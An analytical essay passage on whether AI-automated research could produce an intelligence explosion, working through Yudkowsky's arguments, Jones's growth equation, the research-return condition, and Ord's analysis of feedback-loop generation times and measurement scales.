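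Yudkowsky used a result from population genetics to answer the objection that natural selection may have acted more strongly on intelligence in the later period, hiding a rise in difficulty. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population size. With a 3 per cent advantage among 100,000 individuals, a mutation has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading and needs about 768 generations. If later mutations had brought a tenth of the benefit, they would have succeeded a tenth as often and taken ten times as long, so evolution would have slowed drastically however strongly selection favoured intelligence.

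Hominid evolution is good evidence against the claim that every gain in intelligence takes exponentially more effort. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement, because natural selection, not the hominids themselves, improved their brains. Yudkowsky assumed that if minds didn't become steeply harder to evolve, they don't become steeply harder to engineer either. He admitted that the two difficulty curves could have different shapes, but thought they were unlikely to differ in just the way needed to prevent an explosion. He also discussed whether humans outdid chimpanzees mainly through language and shared knowledge, a threshold that a species crosses once. He doubted that so young a species had already collected most of the gains from such thresholds, though he conceded that records of growth could hardly settle the question.

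Chess provides evidence on both sides. Felten's point was that exponentially more computing power brings only linear gains in a program's rating. But better algorithms also raised ratings. Deep Blue ran at 11.8 billion operations a second and had a rating of about 2,700, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion, a gain of about 500 points with a fifth of the computing power. People wrote those algorithms, however, so the comparison shows that software had room to improve, not that a chess program could find the improvements.

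### Folding Moore's law in on itself

Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why his graph of computing power kept to the same trend even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought faster engineers should beat the trend. If human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, then researchers who run on those computers should need 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the next and 4.5 for the one after. The total converges on 36 months, at which point the formula gives infinite speed.

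He took this as a hint that research would go much faster if researchers could use its results to speed themselves up, though he didn't accept it as a forecast. He also made the stronger claim that any regular curve of rising difficulty steep enough to prevent an intelligence explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers could never have sustained Moore's law.

A steep rise in difficulty prevents exponential progress if the number of engineers stays fixed. Human engineers can keep up exponential progress if companies hire fast enough, as chip companies did. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. With doublings 18 months apart, each doubling took on average about 11 per cent more research than the one before.

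Even so, an 11 per cent rise is too small to stop Yudkowsky's series. Each doubling would take about 55 per cent as long as the last, rather than 50 per cent, and the total would converge on roughly 40 months instead of 36. Diminishing returns as steep as those recorded for semiconductors would barely delay the result, provided that faster chips sped up every part of the research.

Yudkowsky expected that even machines that think quickly would have to wait for factories to be built and physical experiments to finish. He remarked that astronomers who thought twice as fast might just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. But most laboratories close at night, which suggests that, at today's thinking speed, researchers' thinking limits them more than their equipment does. Researchers who thought a thousand times faster could find their equipment holding them back in almost any field.

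For these reasons Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to play much part in an intelligence explosion. He thought an AI would improve its algorithms or spread onto existing hardware before waiting for new factories.

### What he wanted others to formalise

In 2010 the researcher Anders Sandberg surveyed models of technological speed-up and found a "notable lack" of models showing how an intelligence explosion could occur. Yudkowsky proposed to fill the gap in stages. Each side would first write its position as growth curves relating cumulative investment to output, and say which historical observations would rule out which curves. Someone would then put the positions into a common format, with a table of the assumptions that lead to each outcome. The most ambitious stage was to build a single model that covered a wide range of possible curves, gave more weight to simple ones, and updated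 on the historical record.

Yudkowsky's proposal to fit curves to the historical record was an advance on Good and Chalmers, because a curve can be tested against data and Good's "unquestionably" cannot. But Yudkowsky didn't do the fitting. He believed, on informal arguments, that history had already ruled out most of the regular curves that would not produce an explosion. He expected early models either to return the answer he already held or to be inconclusive ("Dunno"). The semiconductor calculation shows why the fitting matters, since his claim about Moore's law changes once the growth in staff is included.

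### The reply to Chollet

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in December 2017 with a point-by-point reply to Chollet, which MIRI published. He said at the start that he was judging Chollet's particular arguments and wouldn't try to make the whole case for an explosion.

Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science had advanced at a steady pace despite the growth in resources, but he blamed human institutions. He had made the same argument in 2013, using a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people on the internet, who chose their moves by vote. Yudkowsky took Kasparov's win, in 62 moves, as a sign of how badly human minds combine, since people can share their thinking only through speech and writing. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example considerably.

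If Thorstad is right that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, AI researchers will face the same decline as human ones, but on Yudkowsky's view they could escape much of it. Past research can't easily show which explanation is right, because people did nearly all of it.

Chollet had also claimed that self-improving systems don't achieve exponential progress in practice. Yudkowsky replied that world economic output has grown exponentially. He argued that people work around bottlenecks, and that otherwise the economy would have run out of wheat in 1200. This fairly refutes the claim that feedback loops produce only linear growth, but it isn't evidence for an explosion, because in his own 2013 scheme steady exponential growth in the world economy counts as a combustion rather than an explosion.

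Chollet claimed that a superhuman AI couldn't design anything greater than itself. Yudkowsky replied with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about it. The example shows that a civilisation's accumulated skill needn't limit what a machine can achieve. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and AlphaGo Zero improved its play without doing research on its own design. Yudkowsky himself said that the program was nothing like a self-improving AI.

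Yudkowsky's most useful reply was to Chollet's statement that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He imagined speeding up the minds of AI researchers a thousand times inside a virtual world, where they could use computers but couldn't do new experiments in physics or biology. He expected them to run smaller AI experiments, because they would want results sooner and would have to use less computing power for each one. Progress might therefore speed up only 50 times instead of 1,000. By comparison, he thought giving today's researchers processors a thousand times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of 5 at most.

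These numbers are guesses, but they are a reply to Chollet's point, because faster thinking would change nothing if thinking speed weren't a bottleneck. The example also differs from Crivello's million copies of an AI, because copies work in parallel, while a faster mind can take more steps in sequence, each building on the last. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that extra time helps research more than extra people do.

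The same numbers imply diminishing returns. A thousandfold increase in thinking speed yields only a fiftyfold increase in progress, an average elasticity of about 0.57. Each one per cent rise in speed raises progress by a little over half a per cent on average.

They also describe a speed-up that happens once. Yudkowsky's example assumes the thousandfold increase, and the researchers' discoveries don't make them any faster afterwards. Suppose that each year's worth of progress, measured at today's pace, takes 10 per cent more work than the one before. The accelerated researchers would finish the first in about a week and the first 41 in about ten years, but the forty-second would take them a full year. That would transform the field, but its pace would be falling the whole time. The pace would rise only if each year's worth of progress also raised the researchers' effective speed by more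 than 10 per cent.

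## How growth can accelerate while returns diminish

Whether Yudkowsky's accelerated researchers gain or lose speed depends on what percentage harder each year's worth of progress is than the last, and what percentage faster that progress makes the researchers. The economist Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 that covers both, and a few lines of algebra turn it into a test for acceleration.

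### Two kinds of diminishing returns

Jones was trying to explain an awkward fact. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, yet output per person was growing no faster. Many growth models of the time implied that more researchers should bring faster growth, a prediction economists call a scale effect. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, rejected it as inconsistent with the record of the industrialised countries and proposed a modified model. In the notation that writers on AI now use, his equation is:

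dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which A improves. In Jones's model of the economy, A is the stock of technology, and in AI research it is algorithmic efficiency. L is research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponents represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

λ is the elasticity of the rate of discovery to the number of researchers working at the same time. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make discoveries twice as fast. Economists usually put it below 1 because people working side by side duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the "stepping-on-toes" effect. With λ at 0.75, doubling the staff speeds up discovery by 68 per cent. With λ at 0.25, it does so by only 19 per cent.

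β measures how fast discovery gets harder as A rises. This is the fishing-out effect in Thorstad's pond. If β were 0, a constant staff would improve A by the same percentage every year. With β at 0.5, the same staff achieves only half its old percentage improvement once A has quadrupled.

Duplication depends on how many people work at once, so spreading the work over time reduces it. At λ = 0.75, ignoring β, ten researchers working for one year discover 5.6 times as much as one researcher would in that year, while one researcher working for ten years discovers ten times as much. Fishing-out depends on what people have already found, so spreading the work over time does not reduce it.

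### With a fixed number of researchers

Dividing both sides of Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

If L is constant, the only factor on the right-hand side that changes is A^(−β), which falls as A rises whenever β is above 0. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so the next doubling takes 2^β times as long. With β at 0.5, that is 1.41 times as long, so if the first doubling takes one year, the third takes two and the fifth takes four. The value of λ does not affect this pattern. A larger staff would shorten every doubling in the same proportion, but each would still take 1.41 times as long as the one before.

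This is the critics' result, and it is correct for a fixed staff, but it is milder than the plateaus that Chollet and Naam described. With β at 0.5, A eventually grows with the square of the elapsed time, so ten times as long yields roughly a hundred times the improvement, and A has no upper limit. A plateau needs a further assumption, such as a finite stock of discoveries.

For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. In percentage terms, λ times the growth rate of L must equal β times the growth rate of A, which gives:

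long-run growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

The ratio λ/β is the *return to research*, r, the number of doublings of A that each doubling of research effort brings over the long run. The formula includes the growth rate of the workforce but not its size. This was Jones's answer to the scale effect. A bigger research workforce raises the level of technology, but only a workforce that keeps growing can sustain growth. In his model, long-run growth depends on quantities that economists usually take as given, including population growth.

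### With AI doing the research

Now suppose that AI systems can do every part of the research as well as people can. A more efficient system needs less computing power per copy, so research labour is the compute available for running AI researchers, K, multiplied by A:

L = K · A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · (K · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · K^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A again gives the growth rate:

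growth rate of A = δ · K^λ · A^(λ−β)

If compute is fixed, the exponent λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as A increases. The rate rises when λ is greater than β, stays constant when they are equal, and falls when λ is smaller. The condition λ > β is equivalent to r > 1. It can hold when λ is below 1 and β is above 0, so growth can accelerate while both kinds of returns diminish.

For example, if β is again 0.5, a given percentage improvement is 1.41 times as hard to find once A has doubled, but twice as many AI researchers are looking for it. If λ is 0.75, together they search 1.68 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 1.41 ÷ 1.68, or 0.84, times as long. If λ is 0.25, they search only 1.19 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 1.19 times as long. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes twelve in every case.

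| Doubling of A | Fixed human labour | AI labour, λ = 0.75 (r = 1.5) | AI labour, λ = 0.25 (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 17.0 | 10.1 | 14.3 |
| Third | 24.0 | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| Fourth | 33.9 | 7.1 | 20.2 |
| Fifth | 48.0 | 6.0 | 24.0 |

By the start of the fifth doubling, both AI workforces are sixteen times their original size and face research that is four times as hard. The workforce with λ at 0.75 makes discoveries eight times as fast as it did at the start, so this doubling takes half as long as its first. With λ at 0.25, discovery is only twice as fast and the doubling takes twice as long as the first. If the shrinking doublings continued forever, they would all fit into a little over six years, so something outside the equation must end this pattern before then.

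*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) illustrates the same threshold with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers. Each researcher writes one a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Progress can therefore speed up even as research gets harder, as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

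Eth and Davidson's toy model assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1. With λ at 0.75, doubling the workforce speeds up discovery by only 68 per cent, so progress slows if the work per doubling rises by more than that.

The return r determines whether growth accelerates or slows, but not how quickly. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, and for a given r, a lower λ brings that factor closer to 1. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last if λ is 1, and 0.93 times as long if λ is 0.3. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. This exponent also equals 1 when λ equals β, but in the accelerating example it is 1.25, while λ/β is 1.5.

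### Two mistaken inferences

Diminishing returns (β > 0) rule out an explosion only if labour is fixed. Once AI supplies the labour, a critic has to show that β is greater than λ, which requires measuring their relative size.

Semiconductors illustrate the gap, although critics often cite them. With the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years, the eighteenfold fall in research productivity between 1971 and 2014 means that each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. (The 11 per cent in the discussion of Yudkowsky's series came from his 18-month doublings.) If λ is 1, a 14 per cent rise corresponds to a β of about 0.19 and a return to research of about 5. Eth and Davidson report Davidson's separate estimates of about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, but caution that both may be somewhat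 high. These estimates put semiconductors far on the accelerating side of the line, despite the field's rising difficulty. Chip progress still didn't explode, because the number of researchers did not double each time the number of transistors did.

Some critics did choose a β large enough to support their conclusion. When each machine in Naam's example builds on earlier work, his rule that difficulty rises with the square of intelligence amounts to λ = 1 and β = 2, or r = 0.5. Chollet's simulated field has the same return, since four times as many researchers had twice the impact. The slowdown in both models follows from this assumed return, which neither critic measured in AI research.

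Proponents make the opposite mistake when they infer an explosion from the fact that AI improves AI. In the last column of the table, AI does all the research, every improvement adds to the workforce, and the workforce never stops improving its own efficiency, yet each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last. The feedback helps, since doublings would lengthen by 41 per cent with a fixed human staff, but not enough to cause an explosion. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow requires λ > β, and he establishes only that λ is above zero.

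A loop that slows down can still be fast for a while, because the handover to AI may bring a large one-off increase in research labour. If labour jumped tenfold overnight, discovery would speed up 5.6 times with λ at 0.75 and 1.8 times with λ at 0.25, whatever happened afterwards. Eth and Davidson give an example with r at 0.7 in which the first doubling after the handover takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a roughly thirtyfold improvement in under a year. They suggest this is very roughly similar to the current yearly improvement of leading systems, including the gains from extra hardware. Progress slows throughout the example, but anyone living through that year would have trouble noticing.

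### Why the historical record doesn't decide

Technology has long fed into research, and growth has been steady. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) sets out to reconcile the stability of American growth over 125 years with rising levels of education and research. Critics could take that stability as evidence that the feedback is too weak to accelerate growth, while proponents could take it as evidence that progress doesn't slow down.

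Neither conclusion follows, because improvements in technology did not automatically produce a proportionate increase in researchers. Throughout that record, humans did the research, and their number depended mainly on population, education and research budgets. When outside factors like these determine the research workforce L, Jones's equation gives steady growth for any value of r, provided that L grows steadily too.

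Suppose two industries both improve their technology by 6 per cent a year. In the first, r is 1.5 and the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year; in the second, r is 0.5 and the number grows by 12 per cent. If AI researchers then replaced the people, so that labour rose in proportion to A, technological growth would accelerate in the first industry and slow in the second. To tell the two apart beforehand, one has to compare the growth of the technology with the growth in the number of researchers.

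*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) argues that American growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years, partly because people became better educated and a rising share of the world's effort went into research. Those increases can't continue indefinitely, so growth at the frontier could slow markedly. Jones also lists forces that might raise growth instead, including the prospect that AI could "augment or even replace people as researchers".

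Technology also fed back into research before AI, because better farming and medicine supported larger populations, which produced more researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that Jones credited technology with allowing the exponential population growth that drove further technology. Over the very long run, this link was strong enough to produce the accelerating growth that Kremer found. But it depended on people having and raising children, and it has weakened in rich countries, where higher incomes no longer bring faster population growth. A gain in software efficiency, by contrast, can add AI labour as soon as a company installs it.

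### A loop through the whole economy

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, ask the same question about an entire economy. In their model, machines do research and find ideas that raise output. People invest part of that output in more machines, which find more ideas.

In the simplest version, machines do all the research and λ is 1. K now stands for the stock of machines, and the growth rate of ideas is K · A^(−β). Output is proportional to A, and a fixed share of it goes into new machines, so the growth rate of K is proportional to A/K. K cancels when the two growth rates are multiplied, so their product is proportional to A^(1−β). If β is below 1, this product rises without limit as ideas accumulate. Aghion and colleagues show that ideas eventually grow faster than machines, so the growth rate of ideas must keep rising. Because λ is 1, the condition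 β < 1 is again λ > β, even though the feedback now passes through output and investment.

They then allow people to keep some of the work. Let a be the automated share of the tasks that produce goods, b the automated share of research tasks, and s the elasticity of output to ideas. In this report's notation for β, growth accelerates if:

[s / (1 − a)] × [b / β] > 1

The first bracket is the percentage growth in machines that one per cent growth in ideas eventually brings. It is larger than s because extra output pays for machines that produce still more output, and this compounding is stronger when machines do more of the production. The second bracket is the percentage growth in ideas that one per cent growth in machines brings, which is the return to research with b in place of λ. Multiplying the two gives the percentage gain that a one per cent gain produces after one full trip round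 the loop. Growth accelerates if the product is greater than one.

In the chapter's example, a, b and β all equal 0.5, and the condition becomes s > 0.5. If s is 1, the product is 2, so growth accelerates even though people still do half the factory tasks and half the laboratory tasks. Charles Jones has since marked one step in the chapter's proof of this case as wrong and credited the economist Phil Trammell with a correct one.

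The general form shows that full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration. For AI research on fixed compute, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so the first bracket is 1. If AI does a share b of the research and people do the rest, Jones's equation gives self-sustaining acceleration only when b × λ exceeds β, or equivalently when b exceeds 1/r. At r = 1.5, AI would have to do more than two-thirds of the research. At r = 0.5, no share would be enough. AI could therefore do much of the research without self-sustaining acceleration, even if full automation would produce it.

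Growth can accelerate while people still do some of the work only if machines are reasonably good substitutes for them. Aghion and colleagues think it more natural to assume that every task is essential and that extra machines can't make up for a shortage of people. In that case, a one-time increase in automation raises research output once and leaves long-run growth unchanged. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth settles at a higher but constant rate. Growth would explode in this case only if machines took over all the tasks.

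If part of the historical β reflects human limits on learning, it will be somewhat too high for AI researchers, though the equation doesn't show how large that part is. Like Thorstad, Aghion and colleagues think that an AI might cope better than people with the growing body of knowledge but would presumably still face fishing-out, the depletion of easier discoveries, since a better fisherman "would not change what is in the pond".

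### What the condition assumes

The result r > 1 depends on treating λ and β as constants. Eth and Davidson defend a steady relationship between research effort and improvement partly by analogy with industries from aerospace to solar panels, where costs have fallen by a fairly regular percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, sometimes over several decades. They acknowledge that these savings usually come from manufacturing practice rather than research, and that most of their support for the formula is speculative or indirect.

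Cunningham and colleagues do not assume constant elasticities, so their version of the condition applies at a given moment. In the accelerating example, if β rose gradually from 0.5 to 0.9 while λ stayed at 0.75, acceleration would end when β passed 0.75. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall eventually because software cannot improve past its physical limits, but they think those limits are probably far above the level of the first AI systems able to do all the research.

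The derivation also holds compute fixed. If compute grows, it adds AI labour from outside, and progress can be fast without being self-sustaining. With β at 0.5 and λ at 0.25, the growth rate of A falls towards zero on fixed compute, but if compute grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at the same rate as compute. A human workforce growing equally fast would sustain only half that growth rate in A. Accelerating growth in AI capability is therefore weak evidence that r exceeds 1 when companies are also buying more chips.

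Fixing compute may also change β. All the historical evidence on AI software comes from a period when computing power was growing quickly. Each increase let researchers try algorithms at a scale nobody had explored, where easy discoveries remained. Eth and Davidson warn that with hardware held constant, researchers would run out of these new problems, and returns might diminish much more steeply than the record suggests. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as for running AI workers, and the equation has no separate term for experimental compute.

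Finally, the derivation assumes that labour is proportional to A. This is nearly true by definition if A measures how efficiently a model runs. But algorithmic efficiency is usually measured by the compute needed to train a model, and a method that halves training compute need not halve the compute needed to run the model. Eth and Davidson expect training and running efficiency to improve at similar rates. They also count a gain in ability as a doubling if it adds as much useful thinking as doubling the number of copies would, which makes the assumption more generous but harder to check. New copies also do not appear instantly, because training a new model can take months.

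Cunningham and colleagues add up the elasticities of the routes by which a rise in A affects the rate of discovery, and growth accelerates if the total is above 1. The direct route contributes 1 − β, which is 0.5 in the example. The route through AI labour contributes the product of the elasticities along it. If labour is proportional to A and λ is 0.75, that product is 0.75 and the total is 1.25. If a one per cent gain in efficiency added only half a per cent to useful research labour, the product would fall to 0.375 and the total to 0.875. Growth would then slow down, even with the same λ and β, because the link from efficiency to labour was weaker.

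## What counts as an explosion

With compute held fixed, the growth rate rises if r > 1 and falls if r < 1. People who argue about an "explosion" often have a different distinction in mind, because the word covers three outcomes. A *temporary speed-up* makes research much faster for a while, perhaps years, before the pace falls back. *Self-sustaining acceleration* is a growth rate that keeps rising without additional chips or people. A *finite-time singularity* is a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, which no real process is likely to follow to the end.

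The "explosive" development in Good's 1962 essay could have been a temporary speed-up. Thorstad argued against sustained acceleration, so both could be right.

### Speed-ups that fade

In the simple model, an r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration. It also rules out a singularity, because each doubling takes longer than the last and infinitely many of them can't fit into a finite time. A temporary speed-up is still possible, because the handover to AI may bring a large one-off gain.

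Suppose human researchers at one company double algorithmic efficiency once a year. The company then hands all the research to AI systems, and discovery immediately becomes ten times as fast. Its λ is 0.6 and its β is 0.8, so r is 0.75 and each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last. A second company starts at the same pace and also hands its research to AI systems, but gets no immediate speedup. Its λ is 0.55 and its β is 0.5, so r is 1.1 and each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the last. The table gives the months each doubling takes.

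| Doubling of efficiency | Tenfold jump, r = 0.75 | No jump, r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 12.0 |
| Sixth | 2.4 | 10.1 |
| Twelfth | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Eighteenth | 12.7 | 6.7 |
| Twenty-fourth | 29.1 | 5.4 |

Only the second company has self-sustaining acceleration, and its curve reaches infinity after about 29 years. Yet it needs five and a half years for the six doublings that the first company finishes in under eleven months. The second company catches up after about sixteen years, when both have improved efficiency roughly ten-millionfold.

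Progress could therefore speed up well beyond its present pace even if critics show that r is below 1, and proponents who show that r is slightly above 1 have not given a reason to expect dramatic change within a decade.

### Accelerating without reaching infinity

In the simple model, self-sustaining acceleration always ends in a singularity. The growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), and if that exponent is even slightly positive, A reaches infinity at some date. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a formula for the date in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He wrote the exponent in the equation for dA/dt, which is 1 + λ − β in Jones's notation, as (n+1)/n. The singularity then comes at time n, where one unit of time is how long A would take to grow 2.7-fold at its starting rate. The second company's exponent is 1.05, or 21/20, so its singularity comes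 after 20 units of nearly a year and a half each, which gives the 29 years.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, whose author is Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, traces this link between acceleration and singularity to the form of the equation. Economists usually raise A to a power because that is convenient and covers many kinds of growth. Ord allows any function f instead:

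dA/dt = f(A)

At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

The curve has a singularity at t* if the total is finite and none otherwise, however fast it grows. The function must also stay above zero, or A would stop rising.

With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, A becomes infinite after exactly one unit of time, so there is a singularity. With f(A) = A, growth is exponential, and the time needed to reach level A is log A, which has no upper limit. The function f(A) = A log A lies between these two. A's proportional growth rate is then log A, which keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential. But from a starting level of about 2.7, the time needed to reach level A is log(log A), which also has no upper limit, so A never becomes infinite. It reaches 15 after one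 unit of time, about 1,600 after two, 530 million after three and a 24-digit number after four.

Ord suggests how AI research might follow such a rule. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because they learn a little from one another, then their total contribution is proportional to A log A. Ord later found that Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with a "technological singularity", had preferred the same form, partly because he could not see how a finite world would produce the infinite knowledge that a mathematical singularity implies.

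Ord concedes that the rule is fragile. Duplicated work or the depletion of easy ideas could push growth out of the narrow zone between exponential and singular. From the integral alone, he would have treated this zone as an interesting footnote, but it becomes much wider once the model includes the time feedback takes.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

In a differential equation, every gain feeds back immediately. In practice, a company has to find an improvement, train a system that uses it, test that system and deploy it before the improvement can help find the next one. The *generation time* is how long one such cycle takes.

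Ord compares the feedback in AI research with a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are usually too short to notice, and a smooth equation describes the rise well enough. In AI research the steps may last months or years.

A fixed generation time rules out a singularity, because only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date and each round adds a finite amount. Suppose each round adds the square of the current level, starting from 1. After successive rounds the level is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3.2 million. This growth is doubly exponential but stays finite, while the continuous version of the rule, f(A) = A², reaches infinity after one unit of time. Any minimum generation time, however small, also rules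 out a singularity.

A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. If the nth round takes 1/n years, so that the first takes a year, the second half a year and the third a third of a year, a thousand rounds take about seven and a half years and a million take about fourteen. The total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. Shrinking only slightly faster than 1/n is also enough. If the nth round took 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many rounds would fit into about a century.

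How much each round adds to A matters far less than how quickly the rounds get shorter. By Ord's theorem, a singularity requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total and that A can grow without bound. In his example, a loop whose generation time shrinks as 1/n has no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A, while a loop whose generation time shrinks as 1/n^1.01 has one even if the nth round adds only 1/n.

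A shrinking *doubling time* therefore does not mean that a singularity is approaching. If the generation time stays at six months but each round multiplies A by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero. Growth is then super-exponential but never infinite. Ord regards this as the default outcome for a feedback loop.

### Solomonoff's shrinking loop

An early model in which the loop itself gets shorter is more than forty years old. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years because a community of computer scientists kept improving it. If machines as capable as human scientists doubled the size of that community, he reasoned, the halving time would itself halve, to two years. He wrote this as a pair of equations:

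dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = a · c

Here c is the size of the community, people and machines together, and equals 1 at the start. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, and R is the rate of spending on new machines. The constant a is set so that the cost of computing halves every four years when c is 1. The first equation describes how spending adds researchers, and the second describes how researchers make computing cheaper, so the next dollar buys more researchers.

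The community becomes infinitely large in a finite time for any positive R. If R is 1, meaning a year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price, this takes 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. The level of spending affects only the date, as did the share of profit reinvested in the bakery.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. For the 11-year case he forecast only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. He also identified the weakest assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate. It had done so because engineers had moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he admitted there was only "a faith based on performance of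 the past" that undiscovered technologies would continue the trend.

Ord reduces the model to a series like Yudkowsky's, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then one year, then half a year and so on, so the total time converges on four years. Unlike most models of an explosion, this one still explodes when separate steps replace the smooth equations, because faster researchers complete each loop sooner.

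The series leaves out everything that doesn't speed up when the researchers do, such as building chip factories. Ord estimates that feedback loops in AI take decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, months for better ways to train large models, and seconds for changes to the *scaffold*, the software that wraps around a model and directs its work. An AI agent that redesigns a scaffold every few seconds is fast enough for an explosion, but Ord expects the improvements to run out if the underlying model doesn't change.

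A minimum generation time would change the shape of an explosion long before efficiency approached infinity. In the earlier accelerating example, with λ at 0.75, β at 0.5 and a first doubling of twelve months, the fifteenth doubling takes about one month. If each round takes at least a month and at most doubles efficiency, growth then settles at one doubling a month. This is steady exponential growth, and it multiplies efficiency 4,096-fold every year.

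Ord finds the following sequence plausible. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. AI systems then shorten the loop, and the growth rate climbs. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth continues as a much faster exponential, until efficiency approaches some upper limit and levels off. In this scenario, growth is super-exponential only while the loop is shortening, and anyone who fitted a hyperbola to that period would wrongly predict a singularity.

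### The choice of scale

Whether growth counts as accelerating also depends on how one measures capability. Each gain of 100 Elo points in chess multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.78, because the rating is a logarithm of the odds. A program that gains 50 points every year is therefore improving linearly in rating but exponentially, at about 33 per cent a year, in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. For this reason, Ord thinks it unclear whether progress in computer chess is linear or exponential.

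The same ambiguity affects Felten's equation, in which a machine's intelligence I improves at a rate proportional to log I. Neither Felten nor Ord makes the following calculation, but it takes only a line or two. Read I as a rating of the Elo kind, so that I = log S, where S is the underlying strength that determines the odds. The rate of change of log S is the growth rate of S, so, with Felten's constant set to 1:

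dS/dt = S · log(log S)

The growth rate of S is log(log S), which rises without limit as S rises. When I goes from 10 to 100, the growth rate of I falls from 23 per cent per unit of time to under 5 per cent, while the growth rate of S doubles. The same behaviour of Felten's machine therefore counts as a falling growth rate when measured by I and as super-exponential growth when measured by S.

The model has no singularity on either scale. The time needed to reach a rating of I is the integral of 1/log I, which grows without limit as I increases, and S can't become infinite before I does. If Felten meant a singularity, his conclusion that there would be no explosion is therefore correct on both scales. If he meant acceleration, his conclusion depends on treating the rating as the natural measure, as the CITP post does.

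But strength isn't necessarily the better scale, since a system with ten times better odds of winning at chess wouldn't obviously do ten times as much research. The simple model avoids this problem because doubling A means doubling AI labour, however intelligence is defined. Other measures of capability aren't tied to a quantity like this, so when a benchmark score rises faster and faster, or more and more slowly, the change in pace may be due more to the benchmark's scale than to the system.

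A singularity is more robust to a change of measure than super-exponential growth is. When a quantity goes to infinity its logarithm does too, so Ord's test gives the same answer for both. Super-exponential growth can disappear when we take the logarithm, since the logarithm of a doubly exponential curve is only exponential. But Ord's result holds only between measures that go to infinity together, and some pairs don't. A system that gets 99 per cent of tasks right makes about one error per hundred tasks, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right makes about one per thousand. Reaching 100 per cent would be impressive but involve no paradox, even though the average number of tasks between errors would become infinite.

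Ord puts the best-known measure of AI agents in roughly this class. This is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kind of tasks METR sets. Other systems might still do much harder tasks with far less compute, and the model might still lack abilities that METR's tasks don't test, such as creativity or learning from few examples.

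A complete explosion in efficiency could still leave a system worse than people at some kinds of work. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord points out that even unlimited compute might not produce good performance where no clean automatic check exists. If AI research depends on work without such a check, the feedback loop would weaken in a way that the simple equation doesn't represent.

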